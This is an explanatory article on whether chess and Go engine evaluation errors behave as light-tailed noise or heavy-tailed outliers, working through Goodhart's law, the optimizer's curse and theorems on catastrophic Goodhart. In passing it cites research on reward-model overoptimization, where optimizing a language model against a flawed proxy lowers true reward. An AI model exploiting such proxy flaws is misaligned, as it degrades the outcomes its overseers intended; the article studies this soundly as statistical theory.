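# Are evaluation errors in Go and chess engines random noise or extreme outliers?

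## What does a game evaluator get wrong, and why might search make it worse?

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves using two main parts, a search and an evaluator. The search looks ahead by playing out possible continuations on an internal board. The evaluator gives each position the search reaches a numerical score for how good it is, without looking any further ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, traces this division to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

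Engines need an evaluator because they can't search to the end of the game. A chess player has 20 possible moves in the starting position and usually more later. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate that a program trying every move would get stuck eight to ten half-moves ahead, even if it examined millions of positions per second. Beyond that point the engine has to rely on estimates, which are sometimes wrong.

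### What an evaluator takes in and gives back

A game evaluator takes a position and returns a single number, on a scale that differs between engines. The position includes where the pieces or stones are, whose turn it is, and, in chess, a few facts the board doesn't show, such as castling rights.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, evaluates a position by predicting the game's result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. AlphaZero's neural network returns a value $v$ for each position, and training adjusts the network to shrink $(z-v)^2$, where $z$ is the game's eventual result. The $v$ that minimises this squared gap is the average result of the games that passed through such positions.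 A neural evaluator trained to predict results like this is called a value network.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go and was designed for games that end in a win or a loss, so its value network estimated the probability of winning. Chess also has draws. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the open-source project behind the Leela chess engine, explains that counting a draw as half a win turns the winning probability into an expected score. A dead draw and a wild position that either side may win then get the same number. Leela's networks have predicted the three outcomes separately since July 2019. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style system that also predicts all three, but its search still uses one number, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

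Stockfish reports its scores in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, but since version 15.1 it has defined +1 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material on the board. For many years its evaluator was a weighted sum of features that experts designed by hand, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it learned from the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so it was trained to match a deeper search rather than the results of games. For version 19, the team used hundreds of billions of training positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

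Different training methods produce different errors. A network of limited size has to give similar evaluations to positions that differ in some decisive detail. It guesses at positions that were rare in training from more common ones. The training targets may also be wrong. In an early version of his system, Braun saved computing time by searching endgames only shallowly and leaving most of them out of the training data. The network then failed to learn how to convert a winning advantage. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the length limit, and the system labelled those games with the score from a shallow search, so more than a third of the new training examples had unreliable targets. Those labels made the next network worse at finishing games, which produced more unfinished games. Errors like these share a cause and are concentrated in one kind of position.

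### How a search uses the scores

Stockfish uses alpha-beta, an efficient way of computing minimax. In minimax, the program assumes that each side always picks the continuation with the best score for itself, and it passes scores back up the tree of moves on that assumption. In an example from Plaat, I have two moves, A and B. After A, my opponent has two replies, which the evaluator scores for me at 3 and 6, so A is worth 3. After B, the first reply scores 2, so B is worth at most 2. The program can skip the other replies to B, because I will play A anyway. With ten moves available at each of six half-moves, minimax would score a million final positions, while Plaat's formula for the smallest sufficient number gives 1,999. The score at the top of the tree is the evaluator's score for one position at the end of one line of play, so it includes the full error in that evaluation.

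AlphaZero and most strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time. On each pass the program walks down from the current position, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average of the evaluations found so far below that move, $P_a$ is the probability the network initially gave the move, $n$ and $n_a$ count earlier visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The program evaluates each new position it reaches and adds the result to the averages along the path. In Braun's example, the network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the average for that move drops, and later passes explore a safer one. After its last pass, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.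 Because $Q_a$ is an average, one wrong evaluation counts for less than it would in alpha-beta, but whether averaging cancels errors depends on how independent they are.

MCTS engines evaluate far fewer positions per second than alpha-beta engines such as Stockfish. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second in chess, while the Stockfish of the time searched 70 million. On the best current hardware, Stockfish searches more than 500 million.

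### Two meanings of "true value"

An evaluator's score for a position can be checked against two standards. The first is the result if both sides played perfectly, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. The second is the average result that a given player would get from the position against a given opponent, which can be any number between the values of a loss and a win.

A score for the starting position of chess can match the average result of real games and still be far from the value under perfect play. Chess players have long believed that perfect play from this position leads to a draw, a value of 0. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish, 50 with each color. As White, AlphaZero won 25 and drew 25, so White's average result was +0.5. As Black, it won 3 and drew 47, so White's average was −0.06. An evaluator that scored the starting position at +0.5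 would have matched the average result of the games AlphaZero played as White, but if perfect play does lead to a draw, that score is off by half the distance between a draw and a win.

Training pushes evaluators towards the practical value because they learn from games between imperfect players. Stockfish's scale is explicitly practical, since a score of +1 describes what happens when two copies of Stockfish play each other. Under perfect play, every position has a definite result, so anyone who checks an engine against solved positions will count some reasonable uncertainty as error. The two need to be separated. Unless stated otherwise, "true value" means the result under perfect play, and "evaluation error" means the evaluator's score minus that value.

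### The puzzle

Suppose that thirty moves are equally good and that the evaluator's errors on them follow a bell curve. The move with the highest score is then overrated by about two standard deviations on average, because picking the highest score favors moves with large positive errors. Among a million equally good moves, the top-scoring move is overrated by nearly five standard deviations. This happens even if nobody is looking for mistakes. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) raises the general worry that a search is an optimizer, and an optimizer ends up wherever its objective is too high. In a chess search, the opponent's replies pull towards low scores, but the program still picks the highest score at each of its own turns.

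Engines still get better when they search more. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, records a match in which an older Stockfish with eight times the thinking time beat an identical copy by 561 wins to 5, with 434 draws. That is a lead of about 218 points on the Elo scale, where a gap of that size predicts a score of 78%. Braun's network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though returns diminished and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. For KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that 512 passes of MCTS per move add about 1,762 points to the network's rating without search, and that strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of passes.

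These results make it hard to believe that search routinely ruins an engine's play, but they don't show that the evaluator's errors are harmless. Search gains real information by following captures to their end and finding refutations, and a rating measures only the net effect of that gain and any harm from picking overrated positions. Ratings are also averages, so a disastrous misjudgement in one game out of a thousand would hardly change them. And when an engine plays a copy of itself, both sides share an evaluator, so a blind spot may never cause either to lose.

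Segan and colleagues measured the harm in isolation, using the video game Heroes of the Storm. Before a match, two teams take turns choosing and banning characters, and the researchers ran MCTS over a network that predicts the winner from the finished line-ups. In real matches, the network overestimated the winning probability of the tenth of human teams it rated highest by about 1.45 percentage points. In simulated worlds where the researchers knew every team's true strength, replacing the network's predictions with the true values improved the search's results by 1.6 points on average (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6), so the harm was real but modest. An earlier version of the network was overconfident because its input statistics leaked the outcomes of its training games. When the search optimised against that version, the network's score for the chosen teams rose while the ratings from independent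 models fell. The same kind of search can therefore be safe with one evaluator and harmful with another. This is only indirect evidence about board games, though, because a chess or Go search sometimes reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result, while the drafting search always had to rely on the network's prediction.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this general problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." A measurable score that stands in for what one wants is now called a proxy, and selection pressure is how hard one selects on that score, for instance the number of candidates from which one takes the best. An evaluator's score is a proxy for the true value of a position, and a search applies selection pressure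 to it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable one. If the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, selecting a high score also favors errors that raise the score, so the true value falls short of it. For example, an engine choosing among thirty equally good chess moves plays the one its evaluator overrates most. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the noise follows a bell curve, a stricter cut-off on the proxy still raises the true value on average, though not to the level of the score.

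Extremal Goodhart is worse, because the relation between score and truth changes where scores are extreme. This happens either because the proxy was a simplification that worked only in the ordinary range or because different rules apply at the extremes. An evaluator that has learned from ordinary chess games that extra material wins may give a huge score to a locked position where the extra queen has no way through. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

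Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, Go players who are ahead tend to choose safe, simple moves, but a program that is behind does not catch up by playing them. Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with other aims, such as a Go player who knows which shapes a particular value network overrates and deliberately builds one. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, without an opponent or intervention, and engines select thousands or millions of times per move.

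### Light and heavy tails

How much damage selection does depends on how often very large errors occur. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. Adult height has a light tail. Somewhat tall people are common, but each further ten centimetres makes a person many times rarer, and nobody is twice the average height. Wealth has a heavy tail. The number of people falls slowly as fortunes grow, and some people have a thousand times the average. More exactly, large values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light tail, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy one.

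If the people in a room have a surprisingly high average height, most of them are probably a bit tall, but if they have a surprisingly high average wealth, one of them is probably a billionaire. A high evaluation can likewise come from a good position that the evaluator slightly overrates, or from an enormous error on a position of no particular merit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends, in their model, on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large errors are. Depending on that tail, it can be merely useless for the goal or actually harmful to it.

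That leaves two hypotheses about Go and chess engines. The first is that their evaluation errors behave like light-tailed noise. A network always gives the same position the same score, so "noise" here means the spread of errors across the positions a search evaluates. If so, the engine's top-scoring move is usually somewhat overrated, but a higher score still means a better position on average, and a bigger search should keep finding better moves. The second is that rare positions have enormous errors, or that the highest scores stop tracking true value. In that case, a bigger search is more likely to reach one of those positions, and beyond some point the scores of the chosen moves would keep rising while their true value levelled off or fell.

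## When does choosing the highest score still raise the true value?

In the simplest model of selection on a flawed score, the score is the sum of two numbers. A candidate, such as a chess move, has a true value $V$, the evaluator makes an error $X$ on it, and the program works with

$$U = V + X.$$

The program takes the candidate with the highest $U$. Whether this raises the true value depends on how that candidate's expected $V$ changes as the number of candidates grows.

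Writing the score as $V + X$ assumes nothing, because $X$ is defined as the score minus the true value. Most of the theory makes the strong assumption that $V$ and $X$ are independent, which means the evaluator is equally likely to overrate a good move or a bad move by a given amount. The model also simplifies board games. It lets $V$ be any number, although perfect play gives only a win, a draw or a loss, and it treats the choice as a pick from a flat list, although a search passes scores up a tree and gains information on the way.

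### What a high score is worth

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. Write $a$ for the variance of $V$ and $b$ for the variance of $X$. If a candidate scores $u$, some of that score is true value and the rest is luck. The density for a true value of $v$ and an error of $u-v$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2b}\right).$$

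The exponent is quadratic in $v$, so for a fixed $u$ the true value again follows a normal distribution, with its mean where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative $-v/a+(u-v)/b$ to zero gives

$$E[V \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If true values and errors have equal variance, the expected true value is half the score. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, it is a tenth of the score. This fraction is always positive and is the same for every score $u$, so a higher score means a higher expected true value, even at extreme scores.

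*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a version of this formula for reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. The paper points out that if regressional Goodhart of this kind is the only problem, the true reward must keep rising with the proxy.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take their estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

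Smith and Winkler's example has three options, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the true value of the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. The disappointment figures come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error had made the original ones too small (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example). So the disappointment is largest when the options hardly differ, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

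The highest-scoring candidate can be the best choice even when it is worth less than its score. If the evaluator's errors have the same variance for every candidate, correcting the scores multiplies them all by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

The highest-scoring move may not have the highest expected true value when the evaluator is more reliable on some candidates than on others. Suppose the true values have variance 1. A sharp attacking move scores 3 in a type of position where the errors have variance 8, and a quiet move scores 1.5 where they have variance 0.5. The formula gives the attacking move an expected true value of 0.33 and the quiet move 1.0. Smith and Winkler propose making this Bayesian adjustment before choosing. *Embedded Agency* says that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat because this adjustment exists, but adds that the Bayesian calculation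 is often computationally infeasible. A chess engine would need an estimate of how reliable its evaluator is in each type of position.

### Choosing the best of many

Now let both variances be 1. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The highest of $n$ standard normal draws averages 1.54 for $n=10$, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The winner's expected score is $\sqrt2$ times this average, and its expected true value is half its expected score.

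Now suppose that one candidate in a thousand, regardless of its true value, has an enormous positive error, and everything else stays the same. These errors vary so widely in size that when two outliers compete, their true values don't affect which one wins. If the pool contains no outlier, the winner is as good as before. Otherwise an outlier wins, and its true value is 0 on average. The last column is therefore the original true value multiplied by $0.999^n$, the chance that the pool contains no outlier.

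| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Chance that the pool has an outlier | Winner's true value with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.99% | nearly 0 |

With normal errors, each tenfold increase in candidates raises the true value of the highest-scoring one, though by less each time. With outliers, the true value peaks at about 1.61, for a pool of around 130 candidates, and then falls sharply. With only ten candidates, the two evaluators are almost indistinguishable. A tester who checked a hundred random positions would find no outliers nine times out of ten.

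Choosing the highest score fails permanently only when the outliers' errors are spread so widely that they have no typical size. If every outlier instead had the same huge bonus on top of its ordinary error, the expected true value would still drop to about 0.97 for 1,000 candidates, but it would recover to about 1.06 for 10,000 and reach 1.77 for 100,000. It recovers because a pool of 10,000 contains about ten outliers, and the best-scoring one tends to have a good true value, just as in a pool of ten ordinary candidates.

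### Why the tail of the error decides

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n selection, which means sampling $n$ answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Its explanation covers all cases with independent errors. If we assume that a candidate with a given, very high score has one more unit of true value, the error has to account for one unit less. The explanation depends on how much more plausible this makes the score.

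With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. A score of 10 is therefore far more likely if the true value is 1 than if it is 0, and this ratio grows as the score rises. If the density of the errors falls exponentially, as $e^{-x}$, an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as one of 10, and the ratio is the same for 99 and 100. If the density falls as the power $x^{-4}$, an error of 9 is 1.5 times as likely as one of 10, but an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as one of 100, so a score that high carries almost no information about the true value.

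Gui and colleagues prove this for true values with an upper limit. As the score goes to infinity, the expected true value approaches that limit if errors are normal, levels off between the average and the limit if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they have heavy tails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems that also cover unbounded true values. It models selection as keeping every candidate that scores at least $t$ and then raising $t$.

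Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, and that $X$ is subexponential. This last condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for large $x$, the sum of two independent errors must be twice as likely to exceed $x$ as a single error is. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the errors was huge on its own. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify. The tail of $V$ must also be clearly lighter than that of $X$, in the sense that for some $p>1$

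$$\frac{t^{p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)}\to 0 .$$

Under these conditions, $E[V \mid U\ge t]$ tends to $E[V]$, the average over all candidates, as $t$ grows, so in the limit selecting for a high score does not raise the average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof covers four ranges of the true value $V$ for a candidate whose score has passed a very high threshold $t$. $V$ is probably not close to $t$, because it has a lighter tail than the error $X$, so a huge error is a much more likely cause of the high score. $V$ and $X$ are also unlikely to both be moderately large, because when errors are subexponential, one very large value is more probable than two moderately large ones. Very negative values of $V$ are rare and need an even bigger error. That leaves ordinary values of $V$, where the tail of $X$ is so flat that the chance of passing $t$ hardly depends on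 $V$. The candidates that pass therefore have the same mix of true values as candidates in general.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. $V$ and $X$ are again independent, $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the error tail must satisfy

$$\frac{P(X>t+1)}{P(X>t)}\to 0 ,$$

so it falls faster than any exponential. Then $E[V \mid U\ge t]$ goes to infinity. To see why, pick any number $c$. A candidate with $V<c$ needs an error above $t-c$ to pass. A candidate with $V>c+1$ passes with any error above $t-c-1$, and as $t$ rises this becomes more likely by an ever larger factor. The candidates below $c$ therefore disappear from the selected group, whatever $c$ is.

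The theorems don't cover errors with exactly exponential tails, because the ratio in Theorem 6 then tends to a positive constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out one such case, with the goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected goal rises at first and then stays flat, because an exponential error that exceeds a given level does so by the same average amount, whatever the level.

Choosing the highest score can still raise the true value when errors have a heavy tail, provided the true values have a heavier one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws, the heavier tail dominates. If the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates tends to 1. True values in board games can't have such a tail, because no position is better than a win.

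### How bad it gets, and how soon

With an evenly spread goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as the score threshold rises, the expected goal climbs, then drops sharply back to its level without selection. During the drop, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. They explain that when a power-law error exceeds a given level, it tends to do so by an amount proportional to that level. A poor candidate needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so if it passes, it tends to pass by a wider margin. The worst of the selected candidates therefore tend to get the highest scores.

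In the researchers' numerical calculations for log-normal errors, the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They couldn't confirm this mathematically and were cautious about the numerical results. Theorem 5 applies to this case, so the goal must eventually return to its average even if the second rise is real.

When errors are independent, choosing the highest score can lose its whole benefit, but it can't do worse on average than a random pick, because a candidate with a higher $V$ always has at least as good a chance of passing a given threshold. Whether a random pick is tolerable depends on the candidates. In chess, a random legal move is usually bad, so an engine that played one whenever its search ran long enough would be useless.

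Kwa and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates, for $n$ up to 65,536. In most cases the errors had half the standard deviation of the true values, so the score was a good guide for typical candidates. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen candidate kept rising as $n$ grew. In five of the six combinations with log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution (a bell shape with power-law tails), it began to fall after 100 to 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the true value.

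For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal across all candidates. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends heavily on how the goal varies, though. In one of their cases, where the goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error, the true value starts to fall only when selecting about the top one in four million candidates.

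Gui and colleagues ran simulations with t-distributed errors and up to 512 candidates. With the heaviest tails, the true value eventually began to fall at every level of correlation they tried, and a higher correlation only delayed and lessened the fall. With the lightest power-law tails they tried, the true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although they prove that it eventually comes back down. They also prove that a defect in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$.

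This makes engine errors very hard to measure. A test of ten thousand positions would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million. But at its top speed, Stockfish would make that error about 500 times a second if the positions it searched resembled those in the test.

### When the error depends on the true value

Everything so far assumed that an evaluator's error is independent of the position's true value. That assumption may not hold in games, because the features that make a position hard to judge, such as an exposed king or a locked pawn structure, also affect who is winning.

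Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. In their mildest case $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal, with covariance $c$. The expected true value of candidates above a high threshold $m$ is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m ,$$

which is the earlier formula with a correction for $c$. They call this case benign, on the condition that the true values vary more than the errors do. The condition is what keeps the fraction positive, since a covariance can't be more negative than $-\sqrt{ab}$, and this lies above $-a$ when $b<a$. Without it the sign can flip. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. But a score like that would be misleading everywhere, including among ordinary candidates, and a few tests would expose it.

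Dependence can also help. A value network learns to predict average results, so an ideal one gives the same score, their average value, to all positions it can't distinguish. It therefore scores the best positions too low and the worst too high, so its errors are negatively correlated with the true values. In the joint normal model, this means $c=-b$, and the fraction becomes 1. The scores are already shrunk, so the optimizer's curse disappears. But training guarantees this only on average over the training positions, and the highest-scoring positions in a large search may be a tiny, unusual subset of those.

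A joint normal distribution is a special case because the expected true value is a linear function of the score, so the relation between them can't change at the extremes. It can change when the size of the error depends on $V$. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ has variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. For every value of $V$ the error is unbiased and light-tailed, and the best candidates are scored perfectly.

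Selecting on this score nevertheless fails to find the best candidates. A candidate outside the middle range scores above 10 only if its true value is above 10, which has a probability of about $8\times10^{-24}$. A mediocre candidate can score above 10 through a lucky error, which has a probability of about $4\times10^{-7}$, so practically all the top scores go to mediocre candidates.

Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected true value at 0, the overall average, but it is actually 1. Among the mediocre candidates the errors are independent and normal, so by the argument behind Theorem 6, the ones that pass an extreme threshold tend to have true values near the top of their range. The expected true value falls from about 0.74 at a threshold near 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, then rises to 0.57 at a threshold of 10. Their main point still holds, because the true value can't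 grow past 1. Removing the errors from the best candidates made the outcome worse. If every candidate had errors of variance 4, independent of $V$, the expected true value at a threshold of 10 would be about 2.1 and would keep growing.

A small change to the example can bring the winner's expected true value back to the average. Gui and colleagues prove that if true values lie in a bounded range and the errors are normal with a spread that depends on $V$, the winner's expected true value tends to whichever $V$ has the widest errors. At an extreme score $s$, a difference in spread changes the log-probability of that score by an amount that grows with $s^2$, while a difference in true value changes it only in proportion to $s$, so the difference in spread eventually matters more. Extreme selection therefore returns the kind of candidate the evaluator judges least reliably, whether average or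 bad.

In simulations of the second situation with up to 512 candidates, the true value clearly began to fall in four of six settings as the number of candidates grew. In the worst of these, it ended below that of a random pick. This can happen even when the score is usually right in ordinary comparisons. In one of the failing settings, it ordered pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

How soon this happens depends on how much the spreads differ. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider right and wrong answers to a problem, each with normally distributed scores. If right answers score $d$ points higher on average, but the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is larger by $k$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

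$$n^{\star}=e^{\,d^2/(2k^2)} .$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.1, the crossover comes at about $5\times10^{21}$, which no engine will reach in a single search. The failure may therefore never matter in practice, even though it is certain as the number of candidates grows without limit.

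Heavy tails and dependence together can be worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal $G$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean $1/G$. For any given $G$, the error has only an exponential tail, but across all candidates the errors follow a power law, because candidates with $G$ near 0 tend to have very large errors. When the error is 100, the expected value of $G$ is 0.02. Selecting for high scores therefore drives $G$ towards 0, its worst possible value. In the wider family of examples they consider, $G$ falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas lighter tails were safer when the errors were independent of the goal.

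El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the goal can be arbitrarily negative. The errors have mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but their tails get heavier as the goal gets worse. The expected goal then falls to minus infinity. Checking an evaluator's average error and variance separately for good and bad positions would not detect this problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when goal and error both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. This is true in their joint normal case, but it can't hold for every kind of dependence, given the results of Gui et al. and Yano et al. for normal errors of unequal spread.

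### Heavy tails and extremal failure are different problems

"Light-tailed or heavy-tailed" and "regressional or extremal" are different distinctions, though discussions of Goodhart's law often treat them as the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, summarises the results as a scale from benign to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. This is a fair summary for independent errors, but it omits cases in which the size of the error depends on the true value.

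Heavy-tailed independent error is a severe form of regressional Goodhart. The evaluator behaves the same way for good and bad candidates and at every level of the score, and the winner is the candidate with the most luck. Extremal Goodhart doesn't need heavy tails, but it does need error to depend on true value, or the evaluator to behave differently at the highest scores. If the chess evaluator that overrates an extra queen in a locked position only counts material, its errors can't exceed the value of the pieces on the board, so they have the lightest possible tail. Choosing the highest score is still a mistake if many of its top-scoring positions are of this kind.

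Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall as the proxy rose, but left open whether the cause was noise that violates the assumptions of their formula or another kind of Goodhart effect. Checking whether the selected candidates are worse than average can separate the two, because independent error can't cause that, however heavy its tail.

For Go and chess engines, then, a histogram of evaluation errors would answer only part of the question, because it mixes good and bad positions and says little about those with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues use a more direct measure. Rank candidates by score, let $q$ run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(q)$ be the average true value at rank $q$. For $n$ independent candidates, the expected true value of the winner is

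$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,n\,q^{\,n-1}\,dq .$$

This requires no assumption about tails or independence between truth and error. The weight $nq^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as $n$ grows, and for $n=1{,}000$ about 63% of it lies in the top thousandth. More candidates can lower the winner's true value only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, so the positions to check are those that an engine scores highest.

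## Can a score between 0 and 1 have heavy-tailed errors?

A score between 0 and 1 can't, strictly speaking, have heavy-tailed errors, because a heavy tail has no limit and the score can't be more than 1 away from the true value. AlphaZero's scale runs from −1 to +1, so its errors can't exceed 2. Stockfish reports in pawns, but its errors also have a maximum, because chess has finitely many positions. Taken literally, the theorems about heavy tails therefore don't apply to any game evaluator.

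Kwa and colleagues answer the same objection for reward models, which also have finitely many possible inputs. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The errors of an evaluator that is usually off by 0.01 could meet this definition, because an error of 0.9 would be ninety times the usual size.

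In games, though, even an excellent evaluator makes errors like that. Suppose a Go evaluator is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 99% of the positions it scores at 0.99 are won. The other 1% are lost, and on those the evaluator is off by 0.99. A higher score still always means a better chance of a win, so a few errors close to the maximum don't by themselves show a problem with the evaluator. It is more useful to check whether positions that aren't really won become rarer or more common as the score rises.

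### Won or not won

We can answer this question by putting the score on a scale without limits, such as pawns or log-odds. Log-odds turn a winning probability $p$ into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes about 3 and 0.99995 becomes about 10. A certain win would be at infinity, so we can't define the error on this scale as the score minus the true value. We can instead assume that a position that isn't won gets a score of $X$, which varies from position to position, and that a won position gets $d+X$. Won positions then score $d$ higher on average, and $X$ serves as the error.

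A won position scores above $t$ if $X>t-d$, and any other position needs $X>t$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a position scoring above $t$ is really won are

$$\frac{P(\text{won}\mid S>t)}{P(\text{not won}\mid S>t)}=\frac{P(\text{won})}{P(\text{not won})}\cdot\frac{P(X>t-d)}{P(X>t)},$$

where $S$ is the score. The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the score. The second depends only on how fast the tail of $X$ falls over a distance $d$.

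Suppose one position in ten is won, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and let $d=1$. If $X$ is standard normal, it exceeds 2 about 17 times as often as it exceeds 3, so 65% of the positions scoring above 3 are real wins. Above 5, the share is 92%. If $X$ has an exponential tail, with $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$, the second factor is 2.72 and the share of real wins is 23% at every threshold from 1 upwards. With a power law, $P(X>x)=1/x^2$ for $x\geq1$, the share is 20% above 3 and 12% above 10, and it keeps falling towards the 10% expected from picking positions at random.

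A limit on the errors helps once the threshold is high enough. If the power law stops at 100, only won positions can score above 100. But only about one position in five million scores that high, and at a threshold of 90 the share of real wins is still 11%. The limit makes practically no difference to a search that doesn't reach those rare positions.

### What squashing the score changes

Turning log-odds back into probabilities squeezes the whole scale into the range from 0 to 1 but keeps every position in the same order. The positions with log-odds above 10 are the positions with scores above 0.99995, and under the power law only 12% of them are won. Minimax compares scores only to find which is larger, so it chooses the same move on either scale. (Practical alpha-beta engines also skip moves by fixed margins, which someone would have to rescale too.)

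The University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) say that a chess program may transform its evaluations in any way that preserves the order of the moves. Stockfish's developers occasionally rescale the scores it reports. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces a developer's note on one such change, which turned a score of 0.78 into about 1.00 without affecting play. So a statement like "the errors are heavy-tailed in pawns" partly reflects the choice of scale. The share of real wins among the top-scored positions doesn't depend on that choice.

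Averages do depend on the scale. If 99 of 100 evaluations are even (log-odds 0) and one is an outlier with log-odds of 100, the average log-odds is 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, while the average probability is 0.505. On a scale from 0 to 1, one evaluation among $n$ can move the average by at most $1/n$.

Squashing causes problems in other fields. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses. Games don't have this problem because no result is better than a win.

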